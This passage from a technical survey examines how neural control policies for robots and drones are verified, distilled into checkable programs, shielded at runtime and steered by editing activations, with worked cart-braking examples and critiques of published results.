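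3. Prune some of the network's connections by setting their weights to zero.
4. Rebuild the model, because the changed policy may reach different states, and compute the probability again.

Pruning all the connections from one input removes that input from the policy's decisions. In an obstacle-avoidance task, removing the x position cut the probability of avoiding collisions from 0.68 to 0.25. In each of the four other environments, the one reported removal changed the probability by at most 0.01.

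They also pruned connections in bulk in a taxi simulation. Removing the smallest weights preserved safety for longer than removing weights at random. Cutting about 42% of the first layer even slightly raised the probability of completing two jobs.

The drop from 0.68 to 0.25 is good evidence that the policy acts on the x position. It can't be a sampling accident either, since both numbers are exact for the model. But pruning an input has the same effect as fixing it at zero, which isn't the same as leaving its value unknown. Without the speed input, the two-unit cart policy never brakes, so it always crashes. Without the gap input, it becomes

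b = ReLU(2v) − ReLU(2v − 5),

which brakes fully at any speed above 2.5 m/s, however far away the wall is. Crashes become rarer. An engineer who looked only at the crash probability might conclude that the gap was unimportant for safety, when the original policy uses it to decide when to brake.

A result that doesn't change is also hard to interpret, because another input may carry the same information. Even a large change shows only that the input matters. It doesn't give the boundary between safe and unsafe values, which a safety constraint would need.

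### Is there a separate part for safety?

In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2025) later used model checking to study the neurons between input and output. They recorded each neuron's activation across a set of states and built a graph whose nodes are neurons and whose links are the pairwise correlations between their activations. One algorithm ranked neurons by their links to other well-connected neurons, and another divided the graph into communities of neurons that tend to be active together.

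The model checker supplies the sets of states to compare. For the taxi, one set contained the 12 states relevant to completing one job with certainty, and another contained the 206 relevant to completing two. The highest-ranked neuron was in the first hidden layer for one job and the third for two, but the communities were about 97% the same.

The researchers then divided the 206 states into 22 critical ones, where the choice of action greatly affects the expected reward, and 184 others. The communities for the two groups overlapped by about 93%. For a cleaning robot, the overlap was 95% between states relevant to running out of energy and those relevant to a wrong room switch.

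These results suggest that engineers are unlikely to find a distinct group of safety neurons to protect or constrain. The ranking of individual neurons is less reliable, especially for the smaller set. With only 12 states, two unrelated neurons will typically show a correlation of around 0.3, positive or negative, by chance.

Gross and Spieker checked the rankings by pruning the top-ranked inputs. For two jobs, these were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs completed. Without them, the probability of success fell from 1 to 0.25, as if the taxi were choosing one of the four possible destinations at random. This confirms that the inputs matter, but the result was expected because a taxi needs to know where its passenger is going. A harder test would also have pruned low-ranked inputs to see whether they mattered less.

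### A verified policy for ordering platelets

*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applied these methods to a more practical problem, ordering platelets for a blood bank. Platelets for transfusion last about five days, so some are wasted if the bank orders too many, but it may run out if it orders too few. A neural policy with three hidden layers of 256 units chose how many to order each weekday, based on the day and the age of the stock.

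The full model has 1,684,220 states, but the trained policy can reach only 5,209 of those relevant to running out of stock. The tool, COOL-MC, builds only this part of the model. It calculated a 2.9% probability of running out within 200 steps, or 100 days, since each day has an ordering step and a demand step. The probability of filling the store completely was about 1.1%.

The model checker can also calculate the probability of a particular kind of shortage. It gave a 1.5% probability that the stock would run out without first dropping below five units, so about half of all shortages came from a single day of high demand. An alarm that sounded when the stock fell below five units would give no warning of these shortages.

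Gross also removed inputs one at a time. Removing the amount of the freshest stock raised the probability of running out by 1,048%, to about 33%. The direction is surprising, because fixing this input at zero makes it look as if there is no fresh stock, so a sensible policy should order more and run out less often. The policy clearly depends on this input, but we can't tell how from this test.

Removing the input for pending orders had no effect. The structure of the model is enough to explain this result. Each order arrives before the policy makes its next decision, so the stock levels already include it. Gross suggests instead that the policy has learned to infer what it needs from the stock.

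Another experiment changed the policy's actions instead of its inputs. The policy ordered 14 units in 11.8% of its reachable states. Changing all of these orders to 6 units left both probabilities almost unchanged. Unlike a probe, this test directly measures the effect of overriding a particular decision.

The neural policy was far from the safest one possible. The model checker also used the full model to compute an optimal policy, whose probability of running out was about 3 in 10 billion. When a model is small enough to solve completely, an engineer may not need a neural policy. Gross's approach is more useful when the full model is too large to solve but the part the policy reaches is still small enough to check.

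### How large a control loop can be

Most robots have continuous states, so their verifiers have to use reachable sets. The yearly ARCH-COMP competition tests such tools on neural controllers connected to a model of the machine. Sasaki and colleagues report that four tools took part in 2026, using the same 12 benchmarks as the year before.

One benchmark resembles the braking cart. A car travelling at about 30 m/s starts 79 to 100 m behind another car, which begins to brake. The verifier must show that for five seconds the gap stays above 10 m plus the distance the following car would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. The controller has five layers of 20 units.

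Akinwande and colleagues tested a new verifier, CLIPPER, on the 2025 version of the benchmarks. It joins all the time steps into one graph, so it can relate a late state directly to the starting state instead of storing a separate box at each step. It encloses curved dynamics between flat surfaces so that the same linear bounds can pass through both the machine and the network. When the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split either a neuron or the range of a state variable, including at intermediate steps. On two benchmarks, splitting at intermediate steps made the final reachable set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states.

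The required property is true in eight of the 12 benchmark problems. The table compares CLIPPER on these eight with CORA, the strongest of the other tools.

| System | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | no proof |
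| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | no proof | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no proof | no proof |

None of the six tools in the comparison solved the last two problems. CLIPPER did compute reachable sets for an aeroplane with 12 state variables, but the required property is false for that system. CORA is faster on the unicycle and navigation problems, probably because it stores reachable sets in shapes that are more flexible than boxes and better suited to systems that turn.

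The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty, since spacecraft docking is hard with only four. The controllers are also small. The one for the cart with a rotating weight has three layers of 100 units, or about 21,000 parameters, and the one for attitude control has about 9,000.

The proofs are also limited in time. The car-following result covers five seconds from a small range of starting states, and the lead car is still braking when they end. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the continuous motion with discrete steps, so the proofs apply to that approximation.

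A proof of the barrier conditions is not limited to a fixed time horizon. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), includes a benchmark that combines a learned safety certificate, the controller and the dynamics in a single network. The verifier must check the conditions at every state in a bounded region. These networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six state variables.

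### From small controllers to robot policies

VNN-COMP mostly tests tools on networks without a control loop, and there the numbers are much larger. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track by proving the property or finding a counterexample. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. But the properties tested on large networks are usually narrow, such as whether the label stays the same when some pixels change slightly. In tests of a set of indoor image classifiers with up to 7.4 million parameters, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, much less than a robot's camera moves between one action and the next.

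For controllers that use a camera, someone also has to define which images the proof should cover. Including every combination of pixels would mean proving that the robot behaves well when the camera shows random noise. One VNN-COMP benchmark, an aircraft taxiing controller, avoids this with a second network that generates the camera image from the aircraft's position across the taxiway, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings.

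Joining the image generator to the controller gives a network with about 203,000 parameters and four inputs, which is far easier to verify than one that takes thousands of pixels as input. The proof covers every image the generator can produce within the chosen ranges, but it does not apply to a wet taxiway with reflections if the generator never produces one.

VLAs are much larger than these networks. With 7 billion parameters, OpenVLA is about 50 times as large as VGG-16 and more than 300,000 times as large as the controller for the cart with a rotating weight. VLAs are also built from transformers, whose outputs are harder to bound than those of plain ReLU networks. The models in VNN-COMP's vision transformer benchmark have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, because the designers had to shrink them to make verification feasible.

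Faster verifiers alone would not close this gap. A proof about a robot in a kitchen would also need a model of how cups slide and cloth folds, and a mathematical definition of what the robot must avoid. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists both scale and the narrow range of properties that can be expressed as current challenges.

Even for small networks, a proof is only as reliable as the software that produces it. The VNN-COMP organisers counted one incorrect or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require verifiers to output proofs that another program can check. Rounding adds a smaller uncertainty, since many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the deployed network rounds its calculations. An output very close to a safety limit could therefore cross it.

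## Can a policy be rewritten as a program that can be checked?

A short program is much easier to verify than a large network. The cart's two-unit braking policy, for example, can be written as three short rules, one for each of its regions. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts network controllers into equivalent trees of such rules before verifying them in a control loop. But an exact translation can be enormous, because a network may have a huge number of linear regions. Most researchers therefore accept an approximation. They use policy extraction, in which they fit a small tree or program to the network's actions and verify the result.

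### Learning a tree from a network

When a decision tree is used as a policy, each path through its comparisons ends at a leaf containing one action. Every state that reaches a leaf gets that leaf's action, so a verifier does not need to bound neuron outputs.

The simplest way to train a tree is to record the network's states and actions and fit the tree to them. But one small mistake can take the tree into states the network never visited, where it has no examples to copy. An older method, DAgger, solves this by running the tree and labelling the states it visits with the network's actions. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built on DAgger to create VIPER, which works as follows:

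1. Run the current controller and record the states it visits. This is the network in the first round and the latest tree after that.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from all the data, choosing states more often if a wrong action there is costly.
4. Fit a new tree, and return to step 1.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

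The weight in step 3 is V(x) − min Q(x, u), the network's expected reward minus the reward it would expect if it took the worst available action once and then followed its usual policy.

Suppose a network controls the cart ten times a second and can only coast or brake fully. The cart starts 90.5 m from the wall at 10 m/s. The network coasts for 80 steps, then brakes for 20 and stops half a metre from the wall. Coasting by mistake on any of the first ten braking steps causes a crash, while a mistake on any other step does little harm. If a mistake loses 100 points on each of those ten steps and 1 point on each of the other 90, the ten steps make up 10% of the recorded states but about 92% of the resampled training set.

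The weight measures how much the choice of action matters, not how dangerous the state is. At 8 m and 10 m/s, the cart crashes whatever it does, so the choice hardly matters and the weight is low. The weight also depends on the reward, so a hazard that the reward doesn't account for gets no extra weight. For networks without a value function, VIPER computes the weight from the logarithm of the probability the network gives each action.

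Bastani and colleagues show that the number of mistakes a policy makes can be a poor guide to its reward. In one example they constructed, a policy that disagrees with the teacher on a vanishing share of steps gets no reward, while another that disagrees on a constant share gets almost the full reward. VIPER's weighting also produces smaller trees. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967.

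### Proofs for Pong and cart-pole

Bastani and colleagues had no model of how Atari Pong moves from one state to the next, so they could not prove that the tree would always win. They could only check how far a state could change before the tree chose a different action. For a stronger proof, they built a simplified Pong in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle guards the fourth.

The extracted tree had 31 nodes and a perfect score in testing. The researchers wrote the tree and the ball's motion as one logical formula and gave it to a solver. They wanted to prove that a ball falling from the upper half of the screen always bounces back up within 40 steps. The same argument applies after every bounce, so a proof would show that the tree never loses.

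The solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Either adding a rule to the tree for that situation or making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem, and in both cases the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

The original network did not fail in that situation, although it may have failed in others. The verifier had found a mistake that the extraction introduced. Neither the mistake nor the later proof applies to the network.

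For cart-pole, a tree with a single comparison kept the pole up for all 200 steps in testing. The proof covered only the first ten steps from a small range of starting states, and it used a linear approximation of the physics.

The researchers also tried to prove stability, meaning that the pole settles upright instead of just staying above a certain height. Neither the network nor its tree was stable, despite their perfect scores, so the researchers fitted a new tree to a conventional controller computed from the equations of motion. They proved that this tree was stable close to the upright position.

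### How close a match is close enough?

Fidelity is the share of states in which the program and the network choose the same action. Suppose a tree copies the cart's network except that it coasts for one more step at 10.5 m. Its fidelity on the network's run is 99%, but it starts braking at 9.5 m and hits the wall at about 2.2 m/s. Extraction can also produce a safe tree from an unsafe network, such as one that brakes one step too late.

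Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, worked out what a decision tree's fidelity to the original network can guarantee. They extracted trees from networks controlling five simulated drones on a 20 by 20 grid. The trees matched the networks on 97.9% of held-out states, and a model checker calculated a 0.3% probability of a collision.

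If the tree and the network disagree with probability ε at each step, they disagree at least once in H steps with probability at most Hε. The network's collision probability is therefore at most the tree's plus Hε. With 200 steps, the limit is

0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2,

which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. To prove that the network's probability is below the researchers' 1% limit, the trees would need a fidelity of about 99.997%.

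Farooq and Iqbal then simulated the networks directly and found a collision rate of 0.2%, close to the trees' 0.3%. Only 7% of the disagreements occurred when a drone was within two cells of another, but this figure would be more informative if they had also reported how often drones were that close. The evidence about the networks comes from the simulation, which does not require a tree. The trees' 0.3% is an estimate, because the model checker used recorded data to represent the other drones' behaviour.

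A proof about the program therefore protects the machine only if the program replaces the network or can overrule it.

### Replacing the network

A tree that controls the machine need not match the network, but it must perform the task well. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, trained about 40,000 small policies, including trees, linear formulas and small networks, to imitate larger networks. On simple tasks such as cart-pole, the small policies nearly always performed as well as the networks they imitated. On Atari games and on MuJoCo, a simulator for robots with several joints, even the best imitation method fell short on average.

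In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) extracted decision trees with up to 1,024 leaves and found large differences between MuJoCo tasks.

| Simulated robot | Network's reward | Tree's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

They suggest that the limit on leaves reduced the trees' performance. On HalfCheetah, Bastani and colleagues' tree came much closer to matching their network, with a reward of 4,014 against the network's 4,189. However, the tree had 9,757 nodes, nearly five times as many as a tree with 1,024 leaves, and their network earned less than half the reward of the one used by Ringer and Tokic.

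Trees grow so large partly because each comparison usually involves a single variable, so the tree has to approximate a curved boundary with a staircase. For the cart, a tree might use one braking distance for all speeds between 9 and 10 m/s. To be safe, it must use the 10 m needed at 10 m/s, although 8.1 m is enough at 9 m/s. Smaller speed ranges waste less space but need more leaves.

Ringer and Tokic also tried shrinking trees by removing the least-used nodes. Some of these nodes turned out to be crucial for reward, so the researchers measured the reward after each cut and reversed cuts that reduced it too much. Pruning this way is risky for safety because a node that prevents a crash once in 10,000 runs would probably look useless in a test of a few hundred runs.

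Another option is to train the tree directly, without a network. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) start with a tree trained by reinforcement learning and compute the states it can reach. If the verifier cannot prove the tree safe, they trace the possible failure back to earlier states, because it is too late to act once the failure occurs. They then start about half of the new training runs from those earlier states.

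On CartPole, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, out of a target of 200. The proof with VIPER covered only ten steps, but it used a different version of the task. On another task, in which a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs produced a tree that was proved to succeed from every starting position in the standard task.

High reward was again a poor guide to safety. None of the CartPole trees with nearly perfect returns could be verified as safe for all 200 steps, and one could be verified for only the first 27. Some of these trees may still be safe, because the verifier overestimates the set of states they can reach.

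*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) avoids the fidelity problem by training a controller that is already a digital circuit. The circuit divides the state space into a finite number of cells and assigns one action to each. Gradient descent can train it like an ordinary network, and the verifier checks the same circuit that controls the machine.

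When verification fails, the ReachECO method looks for a different action in the cell where the problem appears. If none works, it goes back a step and tries again. For the cart, changing the action at 8 m and 10 m/s would not help, so the method would have to change a cell the cart passes through earlier. The controller's actions in all other cells stay the same, whereas retraining could introduce new mistakes anywhere. ReachECO repaired unsafe controllers on three simulated tasks, including docking and cruise control.

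### Overruling the network

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, kept the network in control and used a verified program as a backup. Their method finds the program and its proof together:

1. Choose a template for the program, such as a weighted sum of the state variables. Adjust the weights so that the program's actions are close to the network's, with a large penalty for entering a failure state.
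2. Look for an invariant, a set of states that the program never leaves and that contains no failure states.
3. If the search fails, halve the region of starting states and try again.
4. If it succeeds, look for a starting state outside the invariant. This is the counterexample. Find another program and invariant that cover it, and repeat until the invariants cover every starting state.

For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, one resulting program was the formula −12.05η − 5.87ω. When one formula isn't enough, the final program has several, each with an invariant that determines when to use it.

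The method describes an invariant with a polynomial E, and a state is inside the invariant when E ≤ 0. E must be positive at every failure state and at most zero at every starting state covered, and it must never increase when the program acts. These conditions make −E a control barrier function, and the program supplies the safe action at each step.

The program and invariant together form a shield, a kind of safety filter. At each step, the shield predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state is inside the invariant, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes the program's action, which keeps the system inside the invariant. The proof covers the network and shield together because the shield checks every action.

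Zhu and colleagues tested 15 simulated systems, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. The networks failed at least once on eight of the systems, and the shields prevented all the failures. The table gives five examples. The last two columns show the average number of steps each system took to settle.

| System | Failed runs without shield | Actions overruled | Steps with network and shield | Steps with program alone |
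|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 44 | 59 |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 146 | 514 |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 39 | 55 |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 694 | 1,135 |

The program was always slower on its own, which is a good reason to keep the network. The shields increased running time by 2% to 21%.

A shield can also enforce a new limit without retraining the network. When the researchers reduced the pendulum's permitted angle from 90 to 30 degrees, the original network broke the new limit in 41 of 1,000 runs. A new shield prevented all 41 violations by overriding 414 of 5 million actions. REVEL, a later method, repeats extraction during the network's training.

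### Cheaper shields with a weaker guarantee

Checking a complicated polynomial at every step takes time and memory. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) replaces this check with a simpler one in a method called Aegis. The shield compares the network's action with that of a safe linear controller. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the shield uses the linear controller's action.

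In tests on eight simulated systems, an average of 79 in 1,000 runs were unsafe without a shield. No runs were unsafe with either Aegis or Zhu and colleagues' method.

| Average over eight systems | Zhu and colleagues | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Added running time | 2.76 s | 1.28 s |
| Added memory | 3.34 MB | 0.85 MB |
| Actions overruled in 1,000 runs | 473 | 313 |
| Time to create the shield | 337 s | 112 s |

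The Aegis proof covers only the linear controller, with a linear approximation of the dynamics. Shi and colleagues chose the threshold by searching in simulation for a value that prevented violations with few unnecessary interventions. They did not prove that the network and shield are safe together.

The cart shows how this could go wrong. Suppose it is 10 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s. The safe controller brakes fully, at 5 m/s², which is just enough to stop in time. The network brakes at 4.5 m/s², and the shield intervenes only when the two differ by more than 0.6 m/s². The shield therefore never intervenes, and the cart hits the wall because it needs 11.1 m to stop. A shield that checked the next state against an invariant would override the network on the first step.

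The threshold also mattered in practice. When Shi and colleagues chose it at random, an average of 117 in 1,000 runs were unsafe, more than with no shield. Even with a well-chosen threshold, the shield increased the average time to settle from 13.3 steps to 23.6, close to the 25.1 steps the linear controller needed on its own. This slowdown is surprisingly large, given that the shield overruled about one action in every three runs.

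### What does a safe program reveal about the network?

A shield based on an invariant would keep the system safe even if the network chose its actions at random, so the proof is not evidence that the network has learned anything about safety.

The program may not describe the network well. Zhu and colleagues penalise unsafe states heavily during the search, so the program departs from the network wherever copying it would lead to failure. On the oscillator, 26% of the shield's interventions were unnecessary, which they attribute to the program being chosen for safety over similarity to the network. Shi and colleagues avoid imitation because copying an unsafe network could make the controller unsafe too. They start from a conventional controller and improve it using the reward.

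Some evidence suggests that the network contains useful information. Zhu and colleagues tried many times to train a linear program directly for a pendulum with a weak motor, but failed. With the network as a guide, they quickly found a program that worked. However, Shi and colleagues created shields for several similar systems without the network's guidance, using only a model of the dynamics and a reward.

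The number of interventions does measure how often the network needs the shield to stay within the invariant. On the pendulum, the shield overruled only 65 of 5 million actions. But the network might stay within the invariant without computing anything like it. The cart policy described earlier ignores speed and always brakes at 9 m, yet a shield would never need to overrule it if the cart never went faster than 8 m/s.

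A tree that copied this policy closely would contain no comparison involving speed. An engineer could notice the omission, then vary the speed and check whether the network's braking point moves. A program designed to be safe at higher speeds would have to include speed, so an engineer reading it would not see the network's mistake.

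## Can what is read from a policy make it safer while it runs?

Engineers can use what they read from a trained policy in two ways while the machine is running. They can edit the policy's activations so that its later layers produce a different action, or they can pass the reading to a safety filter.

### Making danger seem closer

In *Latent Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2025) edited the activations of a policy that flies small quadrotor drones through a room full of obstacles. Each drone runs its own copy of the policy. The inputs are the drone's motion and goal, the relative positions and velocities of its two nearest neighbours, and nine distances to nearby obstacles. The network processes these three kinds of input in separate parts and joins the results into 30 activations.

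The policy usually performs well, but it still has some collisions, and further training did not eliminate them. Latent Activation Editing (LAE) leaves the weights unchanged and works as follows:

1. Run the policy in simulation and record the 30 activations at every step. Label a step unsafe if a collision follows within H steps.
2. Train a small classifier to predict this label from the activations.
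3. Using only runs with a collision, train a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier steps, to predict what the activations will be m steps later.
4. In flight, wait until the classifier has flagged three steps in a row. Then replace the activations that describe neighbours and obstacles with the predicted later ones, and let the rest of the policy compute the action as usual.

The replacement activations belong to a moment closer to a crash, so the policy should react as if the danger were nearer. For example, the cart policy that always brakes at 9 m crashes at 10 m/s. If an edit supplies the activations from 0.3 seconds later, when the gap would be 3 m smaller, the cart brakes at 12 m and stops with 2 m to spare. At 20 m/s, the same edit makes it brake at 15 m, but it needs 40 m to stop. The edit makes the policy's existing reaction happen earlier, but how much earlier is not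 based on the distance the cart needs to stop.

Das and colleagues tested LAE on eight simulated drones in a 10-metre cube. They chose 2,600 starting configurations from which the unedited policy collides at least once, and they removed all randomness from the simulator so that only the edits could change the outcome.

| Edit | Total collisions | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,623 | 0 |
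| Predicted later activations (LAE) | 583 | 2,175 |
| Closest recorded activations from before a crash | 2,678 | 1,307 |
| Sparse autoencoder features linked to danger | 2,896 | 1,320 |
| Compressing and restoring the activations (UMAP) | 3,766 | 491 |
| LAE on all 30 activations | 67,951 | 128 |

LAE cut collisions by almost 90%, but the share of drones that reached their goals without colliding rose only from 58% to 64%. Collisions occurred in 16% of the edited runs, so at least a fifth of the drones must have avoided a collision but never reached their goals.

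In the test shown in the last row of the table, the researchers also replaced the activations that describe the drone's own motion, and there were 12 times as many collisions as with no edit. The later layers were then controlling the drone's balance using predictions of its motion instead of measurements.

LAE is also sensitive to its settings. It worked best when the last 250 steps before a collision were labelled unsafe and it predicted 10 steps ahead, which are 2.5 seconds and 0.1 seconds at the real drones' 100 steps per second. Labelling only the last 50 steps left 1,124 collisions, because the edits came too late. Predicting 30 steps ahead caused 60,547 collisions. An engineer who moved LAE to a different machine would have to find these settings again, and a poor choice could be far more dangerous than running the policy without LAE.

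### What the choice of test cases allows one to conclude

The unedited policy fails in every test configuration, so the edits could hardly reduce the number of collision-free runs. The test therefore measures how many known failures LAE fixes, but not how many new ones it causes. Das and colleagues say LAE rarely activates in runs that were already safe, where the classifier is 99.3% accurate, and that performance there is effectively unchanged. They give no collision count for those runs.

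Suppose the unedited policy collides in 50 of 1,000 ordinary runs. If LAE prevents 84% of these collisions, as it did in the test, it prevents 42. If it also caused collisions in 4.4% of the other 950 runs, it would cancel that benefit. The true rate is probably much lower, but the net benefit depends on it.

Selecting failures also makes almost any change look helpful. If a drone clips an obstacle by a centimetre, a small nudge in a random direction will often prevent the collision. The UMAP edit suggests that this happened. It was meant to move unsafe activations closer to typical safe ones, which is roughly the opposite of making danger seem nearer, yet it still removed a third of the collisions. LAE removed far more, so random nudges are unlikely to explain its whole effect. The study did not test random edits of the same size, which would have been a useful comparison.

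A second test partly addresses this problem. The researchers ran the same 2,600 configurations ten times with the simulator's usual noise, so the unedited policy could also avoid a collision by luck. LAE still had substantially fewer collisions.

These results are good evidence that the policy acts on the activations that LAE edits. They are weaker evidence that the policy forecasts collisions, because those activations are computed directly from the positions of neighbours and obstacles. An engineer might get a similar effect without access to activations by shrinking the obstacle distances before they enter the network, but the study did not compare LAE with this approach.

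LAE is small enough to run on a real drone. Its classifier and recurrent network have fewer than 10,000 parameters, and they add less than a millisecond per step on the microcontroller of a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor. In one test, four Crazyflies had to cross a room from different sides. Three hit obstacles with the unedited policy, and none did with LAE, which had been trained only in simulation. Das and colleagues present these flights as examples and do not report collision rates over repeated trials.

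### When the policy does not represent the danger

LAE needs activations that already carry information about the danger. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) tried a harder case with the same kind of drone policy. The goal was to keep the drones out of view of three added surveillance cameras, each covering a radius of 2.5 m. The policy had never encountered cameras in training, and its inputs contained no information about them, so no activation could show where they were.

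Their method, CLAE, trains a second, smaller policy by reinforcement learning. This steering policy receives the distances to the camera zones, and its reward penalises being in view, colliding and remaining far from the goal. Instead of controlling the motors, it edits a few features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the drone policy's activations. Each selected feature f becomes

f′ = mf + c,

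where the steering policy chooses the multiplier m and the offset c at every step. If a feature has a value of 0.2, then m = 3 and c = 0.05 change it to 0.65. No feature represented cameras, so the researchers selected features that correlated with things like sideways movement, changes of heading and distance from obstacles.

Across 1,000 configurations, adding the new constraint reduced the average number of times a camera had a drone in view from 3,597 to 1,151 per run. However, the share of runs with a collision, which the drones had originally learned to avoid, rose from 0.9% to 3.5%. With offsets alone, exposure to the cameras was almost as low, but more than half of the runs had a collision. With multipliers alone, exposure fell by only 4%.

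In the camera task, reading the policy supplied a set of controls, while the knowledge of what to avoid came from the reward and the extra input. Such controls were still useful in another task, where drones had to fly in a square formation. The average error in their spacing was 0.086 with CLAE, 0.247 when the steering policy learned corrections to the motor commands, and 0.797 when it edited all 30 activations directly. All three had the same reward and amount of training. The drone policy's later layers can already keep a drone stable, so a new behaviour is probably easier to learn by working through them.

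However, each new constraint needs its own reward and another round of training. The reward only discourages exposure, and Das and colleagues state that CLAE has no formal guarantee of safety or stability.

### Steering with neurons named by words

Vision-language-action models may offer a shortcut, because developers build them from models that already represent the meanings of words. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) used this to find neurons for concepts such as "slow" and "up" without collecting any robot data.

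Häon and colleagues studied layers with thousands of neurons each. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the layer's output. Comparing this list with the model's vocabulary shows which words the neuron makes more likely. The researchers selected groups of 10 or 20 neurons that favored similar words and held their activations at a constant value while the robot ran.

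In simulation, OpenVLA moved the robot's hand about 28% further with the "fast" neurons active than with the "slow" ones. On a real arm running another VLA, π₀-FAST, the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and the "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements, while the "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference compared with no edit. The speed comparison on the real arm used only the actions that the edited model proposed, while the arm carried out the unedited ones, so it does not show that the arm could finish the task at the lower speed.

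In *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, Tcheng and Zhu (2026) later reported more serious problems. They held 20 "up" neurons in OpenVLA-OFT at a fixed value and measured how high the robot carried objects. At a value of 10, the robot carried objects about 7 mm lower on average in the two main tasks, and its success rate on eight other tasks fell from 96% to 63%. At a value of 20, success on those eight tasks fell to 2%.

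The words describe what a neuron's output resembles in the language model, which may differ from the neuron's effect on the arm. The name of MIND's "+x" feature had a similar problem, even though it was based on the robot's movements.

Tcheng and Zhu had more success with a small learned change to the weights. They trained 256 numbers by reinforcement learning, rewarding the policy for carrying objects higher while still completing the task. This raised the carrying height by 65 mm on average, but success on the other tasks fell to 54%. Scaling the change to 60% of its size kept half the extra height and brought success back up to 93%.

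Holding neurons at a fixed value causes problems partly because the right amount of steering changes as the robot moves. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback to adjust the steering at every step. To raise the hand to a target height, the controller uses the current error in height, the total of past errors, and how quickly the error is changing. Task success fell as low as 1.8% with strong fixed steering, but stayed close to the unsteered rate of 71% with feedback. A controller trained by reinforcement learning reached 74% while steering height.

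A change that sounds cautious may not be safe. In one of their examples, the robot had to put a mug in a microwave, and fixed steering towards a higher path drove the arm into the top of the microwave. Raising the hand is safer above a cluttered table, but not under a shelf or inside an appliance.

Steering also needs a way to decide when to start. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026), an operator watched a real robot navigate and triggered an edit after it took a wrong turn or got stuck in a loop. The edits helped the robot recover, but the operator had to detect the failure first. The policy's own signals may not be the best replacement for the operator. Pham and Luong (2026) found in *Successful but Unsafe* that, for navigation robots, the shape of the surroundings and the robot's recent movements predicted an imminent collision better than signals from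 the policy did.

### Keeping a reading within limits

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, choose the size of each edit from a reading of the activations. They first train a linear probe, which they call an observer, to estimate a quantity such as how high the robot will lift an object:

ẑ = w · x + b

Here x is the average of the activations over all tokens, and w and b are the numbers learned in training. If the estimate exceeds a limit z_max, the controller adds

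u = (z_max − ẑ) w / ‖w‖²

to the activations. This is the smallest change that brings the estimate back to the limit. For example, suppose w = (3, 4), the estimated lift is 0.15 m and the limit is 0.10 m. Then u = −0.05 × (3, 4)/25 = (−0.006, −0.008), which lowers the estimate by exactly 0.05 m. If the estimate is already within the limit, the activations stay as they are.

The edit always changes the estimate as intended, because the formula solves for it exactly. Whether the arm stays below 0.10 m depends on the later layers and on how accurate the observer is after the edit. A probe learns from ordinary activations, and an edited activation may be unlike any of them.

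In simulation, the method made π₀.₅ respect limits on lifting height much more often while still completing most tasks. But clipping the robot's commanded movements also worked well. Height is easy to measure and control from outside the policy, so reading activations adds little here.

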